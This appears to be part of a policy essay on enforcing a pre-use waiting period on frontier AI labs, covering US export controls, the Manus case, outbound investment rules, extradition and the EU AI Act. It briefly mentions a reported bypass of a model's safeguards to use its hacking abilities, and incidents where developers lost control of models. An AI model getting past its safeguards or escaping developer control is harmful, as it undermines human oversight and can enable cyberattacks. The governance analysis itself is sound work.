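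### The order against Anthropic's models

The US government has used export law once to restrict access to a lab's models, for reasons unrelated to the lab leaving the country. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

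The government believed that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had exposed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. It lifted the restriction on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department kept the option of reimposing the restriction.

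The order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, identifies two grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against helping the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. The department had stretched the second to cover every foreign person in the world. The order also contradicted the bureau's long-standing position on remote access, according to the note. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

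These doubts would matter less if a lab were moving abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a provider doesn't release technology to someone by answering their prompt, because that person never sees the weights or source code. Copying the weights to a server in Toronto, however, does transfer the technology. For this reason, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control. The bureau would still need a firmer legal basis than it had in June. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list.

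Redwood Research's claim that the executive can act fast looks right, since Anthropic complied within hours. It is less clear that the executive would keep a restriction in place. The June restriction lasted 18 days, less than a third of a 60-day waiting period, and an exit control has to last as long as the lab wants to leave. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions reports that officials yielded to industry criticism and to fears of foreign rivals gaining ground, though it presents this as analysis, not an official explanation.

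The order also affected the people a government would most want to keep. Up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. Many of them are citizens or permanent residents, so the paper overstates the effect when it concludes that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the engineers out of their own models. But even a narrow control on weights would keep the others from their work, as Rozenshtein warns, and would make it harder to recruit abroad. A Canadian researcher who can't work on the model in San Francisco has a good reason to go home. To avoid this, an exit control on weights would need to exempt the lab's existing staff while they work in the United States, as the second letter did for Mythos.

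### What the First Amendment protects

American export controls on information also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software, and two academics challenged the rules. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for one of them, Daniel Bernstein, in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In the other case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also accepted that code has a practical function, which gives the government more room to regulate it.

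The First Amendment should protect model weights less than source code, because nobody can read weights. A company that copies weights from its server in Texas to its server in Toronto also isn't communicating with anyone. A licence requirement for that transfer would therefore probably survive a First Amendment challenge, particularly if Congress had written it into the waiting-period statute.

The export regulations mostly don't cover research papers and talks, because they exclude published material and fundamental research meant for publication. A lab could even remove its weights from export control by posting them online, but then every competitor would have them too. The lab would give up less by publishing only a method. A researcher could describe a new training technique in a paper and use it in Toronto the next day.

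Congress could try to forbid such papers, but courts are very hostile to bans on publication. In the nearest precedent, from 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A method for speeding up AI research would be much less obviously dangerous than a hydrogen bomb.

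### Whether the president would act

Redwood Research's evidence of political will includes the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security, and the government's purchase of about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. The obvious objection is that the same administration has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Redwood Research reasonably replies that chip sales leave the profits and jobs in the United States, and that the government can stop the sales later but can't easily make a company come back.

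All of this assumes the president wants the lab to stay under the rule it is fleeing. Suppose California had imposed the waiting period. California has no export powers, and a move to Texas is not an export, so the lab could go there without the federal government doing anything. It might not be able to keep selling to Californians, however. If the lab threatened to go to Canada instead, the president might well side with it against California. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

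A president who inherits a federal waiting period and dislikes it could also let a lab leave. Export law and IEEPA both let the executive choose whether to act, and a court would be very unlikely to order a president to freeze a company's assets. The lab might not even need to leave, because the president's officials could enforce the waiting period lightly. Congress could reduce the risk of a president letting a lab leave by putting the exit control in the same statute as the waiting period. For example, the statute could require a licence to send a covered model's weights abroad and forbid officials to grant one unless the destination has its own waiting period.

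A president may instead be too eager to punish a lab. In February and March 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying these measures "slim". The judge had already temporarily blocked some of them, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A lab under an exit order might get similar help from a court, though judges usually defer more to the government on exports than this judge did. If a court blocked the order within weeks, the lab might move its weights abroad before the government could appeal.

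### Manus

The best evidence of what a determined government can do comes from China. Manus, an AI startup founded in Wuhan and Beijing, became famous in March 2025 for an agent that could do tasks such as market research and coding. In July 2025 it closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. Crellin (2026) reports in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that the move let the company get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending capital and intellectual property abroad. In December, Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

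China's Commerce Ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would check whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both were living in Singapore but made the trip. Officials questioned them and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

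On 27 April the commission prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the acquisition. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), another law firm's note, infers that the legal basis was China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, because the office that issued the order administers them. The measures, in force since 2021, let officials review foreign investments that may affect national security and make the parties undo them. The export and data laws that Chinese officials had also considered gave them no power to reverse a change of ownership. O'Melveny describes this as China's first use of the measures to unwind a completed deal.

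Formally, Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, a Singaporean one. *The Meta-Manus deal*, by the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026), explains that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business, including where it developed its technology and where its founders and engineers come from. O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" and named no legal entity, so the company's move to Singapore made no difference.

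Meta said that its purchase had complied with the law, but the deal collapsed. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported on 12 August that a group of former investors had bought Manus back for $2 billion. The Chinese technology company Tencent took over the stake once held by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, and became the largest shareholder. Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reported that Manus was operating independently under its founders again by early September.

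China has since made it harder for companies to leave. Rules in force since 1 July 2026 prohibit companies in sensitive industries from transferring technical staff across borders without approval. The Nation Thailand reports that such transfers can include sending employees to work abroad, giving technical advice across borders and arranging training. Officials can also fine companies or order investors to sell their shares. According to Tom's Hardware, AI experts at private Chinese companies now need approval to travel abroad.

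The Chinese government's power over the Manus deal came mainly from having the two founders within its reach once they had returned to China. It could not arrest anyone in Singapore or seize the company's offices there. Meta may also have been less willing to resist because it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. A founder with no family or property in China, selling to a company that did no business there, might have been able to refuse the summons and keep the deal.

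The United States could copy only part of this. It can review and block foreign purchases of American companies, and prosecutors can ask a judge to confiscate a defendant's passport. The State Department can revoke the passport of someone whose activities abroad seriously damage national security. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), which involved a former CIA officer who was exposing agents. But officials can't summon a researcher who has broken no law and forbid them to leave the country.

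Manus was also much easier to move than a frontier lab. It doesn't train its own models, and its agent runs on Western ones, so it had no huge cluster to take along. It left China in a single summer, and the government intervened only after an American company had bought it. The order came almost four months after Meta's announcement, well after a 60-day waiting period would have run out, and the buyback took more than three further months. The law firm Withers mentions reports that Manus staff worked from Meta's Singapore offices during the review, and no order can undo what Meta's engineers learned from them.

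### Threats to leave

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the digital market, said there was no point in attempting blackmail. Altman had threatened only to withdraw a product, which is far easier than moving a laboratory, but two days after his remark he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the act in 2024, with duties for developers of general-purpose models, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the code of practice that explains how to meet them.

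In 2025, OpenAI needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to oppose its plan to restructure, because a charity controlled the company. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort. OpenAI denied having such plans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. In October Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring and announced that the terms included a commitment to stay in California. The state has no export controls, but OpenAI needed Bonta's agreement and could not avoid that by moving to another state.

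Neither episode involved a lab trying to leave the United States, so they are limited evidence for Redwood Research's conclusion that a threat to leave would be empty. The conclusion is probably right about whole companies, as long as the president wants to keep them, but it is much less certain for smaller moves. A lab opposing a waiting period could threaten to put its next research cluster in Norway. Current law would let it do so while keeping its headquarters in San Francisco, and the government might even welcome the move as an export success. Legislators could make that threat worthless by applying the waiting period to everything the company does, wherever its chips are.

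## Rules that bind citizens and companies abroad

A waiting period that applied to everything an American company does, wherever its chips are, would rest on nationality, which the Supreme Court accepted as a basis for jurisdiction in *Blackmer*. The United States routinely applies its laws to its nationals abroad, even when their conduct is legal where they are. It taxes its citizens wherever they live, and an American in Paris who does business with Iran may be breaking American law. Deciding who counts as American is harder, because the definition varies by statute.

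### Who the rule can cover

Under US export law, the term "US person" covers citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. If a San Francisco lab opens a branch in Toronto, the branch is a US person, but a subsidiary that the lab incorporates in Canada is not, even if the lab owns every share.

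Congress could close this gap by holding the parent responsible. Since 2012, US sanctions have prohibited foreign companies that Americans own or control from dealing with Iran, and the American parent pays the penalty if they do. Congress could use the same wording for a waiting period, but a lab could avoid the rule by making a Toronto company its parent and the San Francisco office a subsidiary, which would leave no American parent to penalize.

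A Canadian engineer without a green card counts as a US person while working at a lab in San Francisco, but not after moving back to Canada. The lab can't avoid the rules by giving restricted work to its Canadian staff in Canada, because a company is responsible for what its employees do in their jobs. But the engineer can resign and do the same work for another employer in Toronto.

Dual nationals can be bound by the laws of both countries, because each may treat them as fully its own. In *Kawakita v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld the treason conviction of a man with American and Japanese citizenship who had abused American prisoners of war in Japan, ruling that his Japanese citizenship was no defence.

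Americans can renounce their citizenship, normally by appearing before a consular officer abroad. They are then free of rules that depend on citizenship, but remain liable for anything they did earlier. Renouncing can be expensive for a successful AI researcher. When people worth $2 million or more renounce, the tax code treats most of them as having sold everything they own the day before, and taxes gains above roughly $900,000. A researcher whose wealth is in shares of a private lab could owe a large sum without being able to sell the shares to pay it.

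### Americans in China's chip industry

The best evidence on how people respond to a rule of this kind comes from Chinese chipmaking. Section 744.6 of the US export regulations restricts what US persons may do, rather than where goods may go. For years it covered only help with nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don’t Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons*. The government broadened it in March 2021 and defined "support".

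In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on US persons to chips, requiring them to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. The rule covered factories making logic chips at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, or more advanced kinds of memory. As K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) points out, it applied even if no American goods were involved. An American engineer without a licence could therefore break it by repairing a Japanese machine at one of these factories.

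The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 US citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, according to Geek News Central's *American Executives Working in China Affected by U.S. Chip Restrictions* (2022). Several had worked in the American chip industry and become citizens before going back to China, according to Cao's *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*. One was Gerald Yin, who spent 20 years in Silicon Valley before founding the equipment maker AMEC in 2004. Asia Business Daily's *What about US export controls* counted six US citizens among AMEC's senior executives and key researchers.

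Employers reacted within days. Daily Maverick (2022) reported that the American suppliers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had pulled employees out of Yangtze Memory, China's most advanced maker of memory chips. ASML, a Dutch company and so not itself a US person, barred its American staff from supporting Chinese customers. Even Naura, a Chinese equipment maker based in Beijing, suspended its American employees, according to Mezha.Media.

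These companies may have done more than the law required. A Commerce Department official said at the time that the department had scoped the measures narrowly. The current text, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, applies the chip provisions to people who authorise the shipment or transfer of certain items, or who deliver or service them. It excludes clerical work and anything else not directly related to supplying or servicing them. An American could apparently still manage a Chinese chipmaker's sales team. *China Semiconductor Regulations, Episode II* (Whitten, Maberry and colleagues, 2022), written by export lawyers two months after the rule, similarly advised that Americans at these companies could keep contributing, keep their citizenship and comply. But a wilful breach of export law can bring 20 years in prison, and few company lawyers would risk relying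 on a narrow reading in the first week.

Gordon (2022) wrote that the rule might force hundreds of Chinese-American executives to choose between their citizenship and their job. Yin appears to have chosen his job, since AMEC's 2024 annual report listed him as a Chinese citizen and earlier reports had listed him as American. AMEC's sales had nearly doubled since 2022, but this is weak evidence about the rule's effect, because Chinese factories were also buying more Chinese equipment when they could no longer get all the American machines they wanted. The rule clearly moved Americans out of some jobs very quickly, but there is much less evidence that the work went undone.

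Section 744.6 as written would not help with a waiting period. It covers AI research only where the research supports one of the listed weapons or military-intelligence uses. The bureau brought in chipmaking by stating that chipmaking "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, and it would need an equally long argument to cover AI research that might speed up more AI research. The chip provisions also exempt individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, unless a Chinese owner holds a majority stake in the company. An American at a lab in Toronto or London would be exempt, and a departing lab would be most likely to move to one of those cities.

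The section's older provisions on weapons are better worded. They count as support "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the forbidden activity. If Congress used that phrase for labs that ignore the waiting period, an American working at one would have to quit, because staying on the payroll would be illegal even if a colleague carried out the forbidden step.

### Investing in a lab abroad

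Americans abroad also bring money or connections to investors. Pillsbury's *Taking a Closer Look at the COINS Act* traces the US rules on outbound investment to Executive Order 14105, under which Treasury Department regulations took effect on 2 January 2025. McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) explains that the regulations restrict US persons from investing in companies with ties to China, Hong Kong or Macau that work on AI, quantum computing or semiconductors.

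For AI, the main test is the computing power used in training. A US person may not invest in a covered company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about three times what DeepSeek used for V3. The limit is 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. An investment is legal if the model's training used between 10²³ operations and the relevant limit, but the investor must report it to the Treasury within 30 days of closing. Investment is prohibited regardless of computing power if the model is made exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance work.

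The rules also cover Americans who invest through foreign companies. A US person who holds more than half the votes in a foreign entity must take all reasonable steps to stop it from making a deal that would be illegal for an American. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* adds that US persons may not knowingly direct such a deal by a foreign investor. An American partner in a Singapore fund therefore can't direct its investment in a Beijing lab, but the regulations let that partner step aside while the others decide.

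Congress put the programme into statute through the COINS Act, part of the annual defence bill that became law on 18 December 2025. According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), the act will add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered, as well as Venezuela for as long as it remains under the Maduro regime. It also adds supercomputing to the technologies covered. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write new regulations, and the old ones apply in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The act lapses after seven years, counted from enactment according to *COINS Act* (2026) on Military.com, unless Congress renews it.

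These rules would not stop an American from funding a lab that had moved to Toronto. Congress could change that by defining the covered companies by what they do instead of where they come from. Americans would then be barred from investing in any developer, whether in Canada or China, that had a model above 10²⁵ operations and did not observe a waiting period. The provisions on controlled entities and on directing foreign deals could stay as they are. Congress would have to remove the exemption for publicly traded shares, because otherwise the lab could list on a stock exchange and sell shares to Americans.

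A rule like this would have an advantage over most penalties because it would work before anyone broke the waiting period. Investors' lawyers would ask the lab to promise in writing that it would comply, and the promise would last as long as they stayed invested. But the rule would not bind a Gulf sovereign wealth fund or a Japanese conglomerate, and a frontier lab needs so much money that it would approach foreign investors of that kind anyway. The Treasury might also struggle to police the rule. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that Congress authorised up to $150 million for the existing programme, while the Treasury asked for less than $10 million and seven new civilian staff.

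### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A September 2026 bill would threaten both AI companies and the people who work for them with penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now S. 5493, to prohibit AI that outperforms people in most domains or could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

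The bill goes much further than a waiting period, which only delays one use of a model. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes a clause that would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even inside a company, a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, so a developer could not have such a model at all. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, argues that on the sponsors' own description it would outlaw systems that the leading labs already run. That seems a fair reading of "automate".

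A company that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which would matter to an engineer who suspected what a colleague was doing with the model and chose not to ask.

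The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, mostly plan to deal with development abroad by other means. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, but does not mention Americans who work in other countries. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would have to pursue the international agreements with the State Department. Because of the presumption against extraterritoriality, a ban on what any "person" may do would not apply to an American in Toronto unless another clause clearly extended it abroad.

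The ban on funding would probably have some effect abroad even without a clause extending it there, because an investor who wires money from New York to a Toronto lab is acting in New York. The threat of dissolution would not work against a company with a Canadian charter, and it could encourage a worried lab to get one early.

Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear law also offers a model for covering Americans abroad, which an AI statute could copy in two sentences. The Atomic Energy Act forbids any person, "inside or outside of the United States", from knowingly taking part in developing an atomic weapon, and it expressly covers offences that American nationals commit abroad.

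The bill is unlikely to pass the current Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against only recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican votes. Such a narrow bill would look more like a waiting period, and its drafters would have to decide whether to cover Americans abroad.

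### Bribery and stem cells

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which forbids bribing foreign officials to win business, is the best-known American law that applies to people abroad. Since 1998 it has covered bribery that American citizens and companies commit entirely outside the United States. It also covers foreign companies with shares on American exchanges. Siemens, the German engineering group, paid American authorities $800 million in 2008 to settle charges under the act over its dealings in several countries. If the waiting period used the act's definitions, a lab that moved to Toronto but kept a New York listing would still have to observe the wait.

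The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act is easier to enforce than a similar law on AI research would be. Other rich countries forbid bribery too, largely because of an international convention that the United States promoted, so foreign police have their own reasons to help. Bribes also leave bank records. But enforcement depends on the president. Donald Trump paused it in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed it four months later with narrower priorities.

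Germany's stem cell law is a closer parallel for researchers who want to do work that is legal elsewhere. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 banned research on human embryonic stem cells, except for imported lines that already existed at the start of that year, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. Under general German criminal law, someone in Germany who helps with an act abroad can be guilty even if the act is legal where it happens. A biologist in Munich who advised colleagues in Stockholm on newer cells therefore risked prosecution. Professors who were civil servants had further reason to worry, because parts of the criminal code apply to German officials even when they are abroad.

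The German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, complained in 2006 that this was cutting German scientists off from international projects. Parliament amended the act in 2008 to cover only stem cells located in Germany, and moved the cut-off date to May 2007. The threat had changed behaviour without many prosecutions, which is encouraging for a waiting period. But the people it deterred were respected scientists with a good case, and they got the law changed in six years. AI researchers who could not work with colleagues in London would make the same complaint, and much richer employers would back them.

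### Ten researchers in Toronto

Suppose ten Americans resign from a San Francisco lab, move to Toronto and found a company with Canadian and Gulf money. They take no model weights. Congress has applied the waiting period to US citizens everywhere, and Canada has no such rule. For the first few years they probably break no law, because no new model they train is much stronger than existing ones. Then they catch up, finish a frontier model and, on the third day after finishing it, start using it to develop its successor.

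Prosecutors would have to prove that someone used a particular model for a particular purpose before a particular date. The proof is in logs on the company's computers. If the company rents those computers from an American cloud provider, the CLOUD Act of 2018 allows a US court to order the provider to hand over data it controls, even from a server in Canada. But the provider may hold little beyond bills and encrypted files.

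If the company owns its computers, the Justice Department would have to ask the Canadian government for help. Under the two countries' 1985 legal assistance treaty, Canadian police could search for the logs even if the conduct is not a crime in Canada, but Canada can refuse a request that goes against its public interest.

People are a more likely source of evidence. A US court can summon an American living abroad to testify, as one did with Harry Blackmer, and prosecutors can offer immunity to an employee who fears self-incrimination. The case would most likely begin with someone who fell out with the founders and returned home.

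Bringing the founders to trial would be harder. Extradition treaties generally require dual criminality: the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries. The treaty with Canada requires an offence punishable by more than a year in prison. Using a model on the third day is not a crime in Canada, so a Canadian judge would have to release the founders. If Canada adopted its own waiting period with criminal penalties, which it might do to meet a comparable-law condition, this obstacle would largely disappear.

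Prosecutors might satisfy dual criminality by charging a different offence, one that is a crime in both countries. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in Vancouver in 2018 at American request. The underlying dispute concerned US sanctions on Iran that Canada did not share. But she was charged with deceiving a bank about Huawei's business there, and in 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that this was fraud in either country. She spent almost three years on bail before a deal with prosecutors ended the case. Founders who falsely told an American investor or bank that they had observed the waiting period would risk extradition in the same way. So would founders who had taken weights or secret documents, since stealing trade secrets is a crime in both countries.

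Extradition would fail in some places. The United States has no extradition treaty with the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany generally refuse to extradite their own citizens to the United States, so a founder with French and American passports could live in Paris with little risk of being sent to America for trial.

An indictment would still be a deterrent without a trial. If prosecutors file it in time, it can stay open for decades. The founders could not visit their parents in Ohio or attend a conference in San Francisco without risking arrest, and they would have to check the extradition law of every country they planned to visit. A 28-year-old who expects to move back one day would have a lot to lose. Unlike a refusal to ship more chips, a criminal charge can also deter a lab that only wants to skip 60 days, because it punishes what has already happened.

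Property at home gives people who move abroad another reason to comply. Former employees of a leading lab often still hold its shares, which may be worth more than anything the new company pays them, and a court can seize those shares to satisfy a fine. The president could also freeze their assets under the emergency powers that would apply to a departing firm. Someone planning ahead would sell first, which Blackmer did not do, but shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

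The rule is weakest against the founders' colleagues. By the time the company has a frontier model, it employs several hundred people, most of them probably Canadian, British, Indian or Chinese. These foreigners break no American law by working in Toronto. Prosecutors might charge them as accomplices, but the Second Circuit rejected that approach under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), which concerned a British executive working in Paris for the French engineering group Alstom. The court held that the government could not use conspiracy or complicity to charge a foreigner outside the categories of people the act covers. A waiting-period statute could explicitly cover foreign employees, but the United States would then be claiming authority over a Canadian who works in Canada for a Canadian company, and could not justify that by nationality.

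The ten Americans could avoid the rule by leaving the company shortly before its model became strong enough to be covered. By then, their Canadian colleagues would know how to do the work.

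## Making access to a market depend on following the rules

Once the ten Americans have left, the Toronto company has no tie of nationality to the United States, but it probably still wants American customers. The United States could therefore ban the sale of any model whose developer did not observe the waiting period. This market-access condition would apply regardless of who owns the developer, where it is based or what citizenship its engineers hold. Moving to Toronto would not help the company avoid the ban, because selling a model to a bank in Chicago is conduct inside the United States. The presumption against extraterritoriality would be little obstacle, because a court would probably treat the sale as the statute's focus.

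### Bradford's five conditions

The EU has the longest record of changing what foreign companies do by regulating what they sell. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and gave five conditions for it. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and they must govern something that can't easily move, usually consumers. Finally, making a separate product for the EU must cost companies more than following EU rules everywhere.

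The EU market has 450 million consumers, according to Alex Engler's 2022 Brookings analysis, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, think most large AI providers would find it too attractive to leave. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a frontier lab can evidently do without a market of more than a billion people. The US market is probably harder to give up than the EU's or China's, because so many of the companies that pay for AI are American.

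Regulatory capacity is less certain. Almada and Radu rated the EU highly in 2024, citing its early work on AI and its decades of experience with product safety. The European Commission's AI Office has since become responsible for supervising general-purpose models. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The office can also consult outside experts, who held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The office's team is small for checking the work of several companies with thousands of employees each, though few other governments have a larger one.

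Almada and Radu judged that the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models were stricter than other countries' practices in February 2024. A waiting period would be stricter still, since no country has one.

Customers are also hard to move, although a Frankfurt bank could buy a model through its New York office and send the results home. The EU's AI Act addresses this by covering AI systems run abroad if their output is used in the EU.

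The last condition, the cost of making a separate product, depends on which part of a model the rule affects. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that splitting a product is expensive when the developer has to change something fundamental early on and then maintain two versions. Training a second frontier model for one market would be very expensive, but turning off a feature for users there costs very little, and software companies do it routinely.

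### Comply everywhere, split or withdraw

A company that must follow a rule to sell in a market can follow it everywhere, make a separate version of its product for that market, or stop selling there. The example below uses invented figures to show when each option is cheapest.

Suppose a Toronto lab makes $10 billion a year in profit on sales of $40 billion, and 30% of both come from the regulating state. Withdrawing from that state would cost it $3 billion a year in profit. Offering a separate version there would cost $0.2 billion a year if only the settings differ, but $5 billion if the lab has to develop a separate model. Each 30 days of waiting would cost $1 billion in lost profit across all markets.

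| Rule | Comply everywhere | Separate version | Withdraw | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish documents about the model | $0.02bn | $0.22bn | $3bn | Comply everywhere |
| Turn off a popular feature | $1bn | $0.5bn | $3bn | Separate version |
| Wait 60 days | $2bn | $5.6bn | $3bn | Comply everywhere |
| Wait 180 days | $6bn | $6.8bn | $3bn | Withdraw |

Turning off the feature everywhere loses $1 billion. A separate version for the regulating state loses only that state's 30% share, or $0.3 billion, and costs $0.2 billion to maintain. For the 60-day wait, a separate version costs $5 billion to develop, plus $0.6 billion for the state's 30% share of the $2 billion cost of delay.

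The lab would withdraw once the wait exceeded 90 days, the top of the range Amodei proposed. If the regulating state provided only 15% of the lab's profit, the limit would be 45 days, and even a 60-day rule would drive the lab out. Two states of that size with the same rule would raise the limit back to 90 days. A government that wants to use market access to enforce a long wait therefore needs either a very large market or allies that impose the same condition.

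How much waiting hurts a company also depends on what its competitors do. If every company selling in the United States has to wait, the rule does not put the Toronto lab at a disadvantage to those companies. The lab is at a disadvantage only to developers that have given up the American market, which have less money for research as a result.

### What the EU AI Act requires of a developer abroad

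The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the most developed law of this kind. Under *Article 2*, it applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. A Toronto lab that offers its model in the EU therefore takes on the Act's duties, and moving its headquarters would not remove them.

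Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Some of these duties don't apply to free open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

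A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, as the chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows. The representative keeps a copy of the documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. This gives the Commission someone in Europe to deal with, but the representative may know little about what happens in the provider's laboratory.

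Several of the duties concern training, even when all of it took place outside the EU. The technical documentation must describe how the developer trained the model, on what data and with how much computing power. The copyright policy must cover training in any country. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. They must also protect the model's "physical infrastructure", which for the Toronto lab could be a data centre in Quebec.

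These duties still centre on the release of a product. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory text, calls for evaluations in particular before a model first goes on the market. The Commission's press release, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists loss of control among the systemic risks. This risk is close to the danger a waiting period addresses, but the Act does not limit how soon a developer may use one model to build the next.

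The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. According to the Commission's *Article 101* page, fines for intentional or negligent breaches can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

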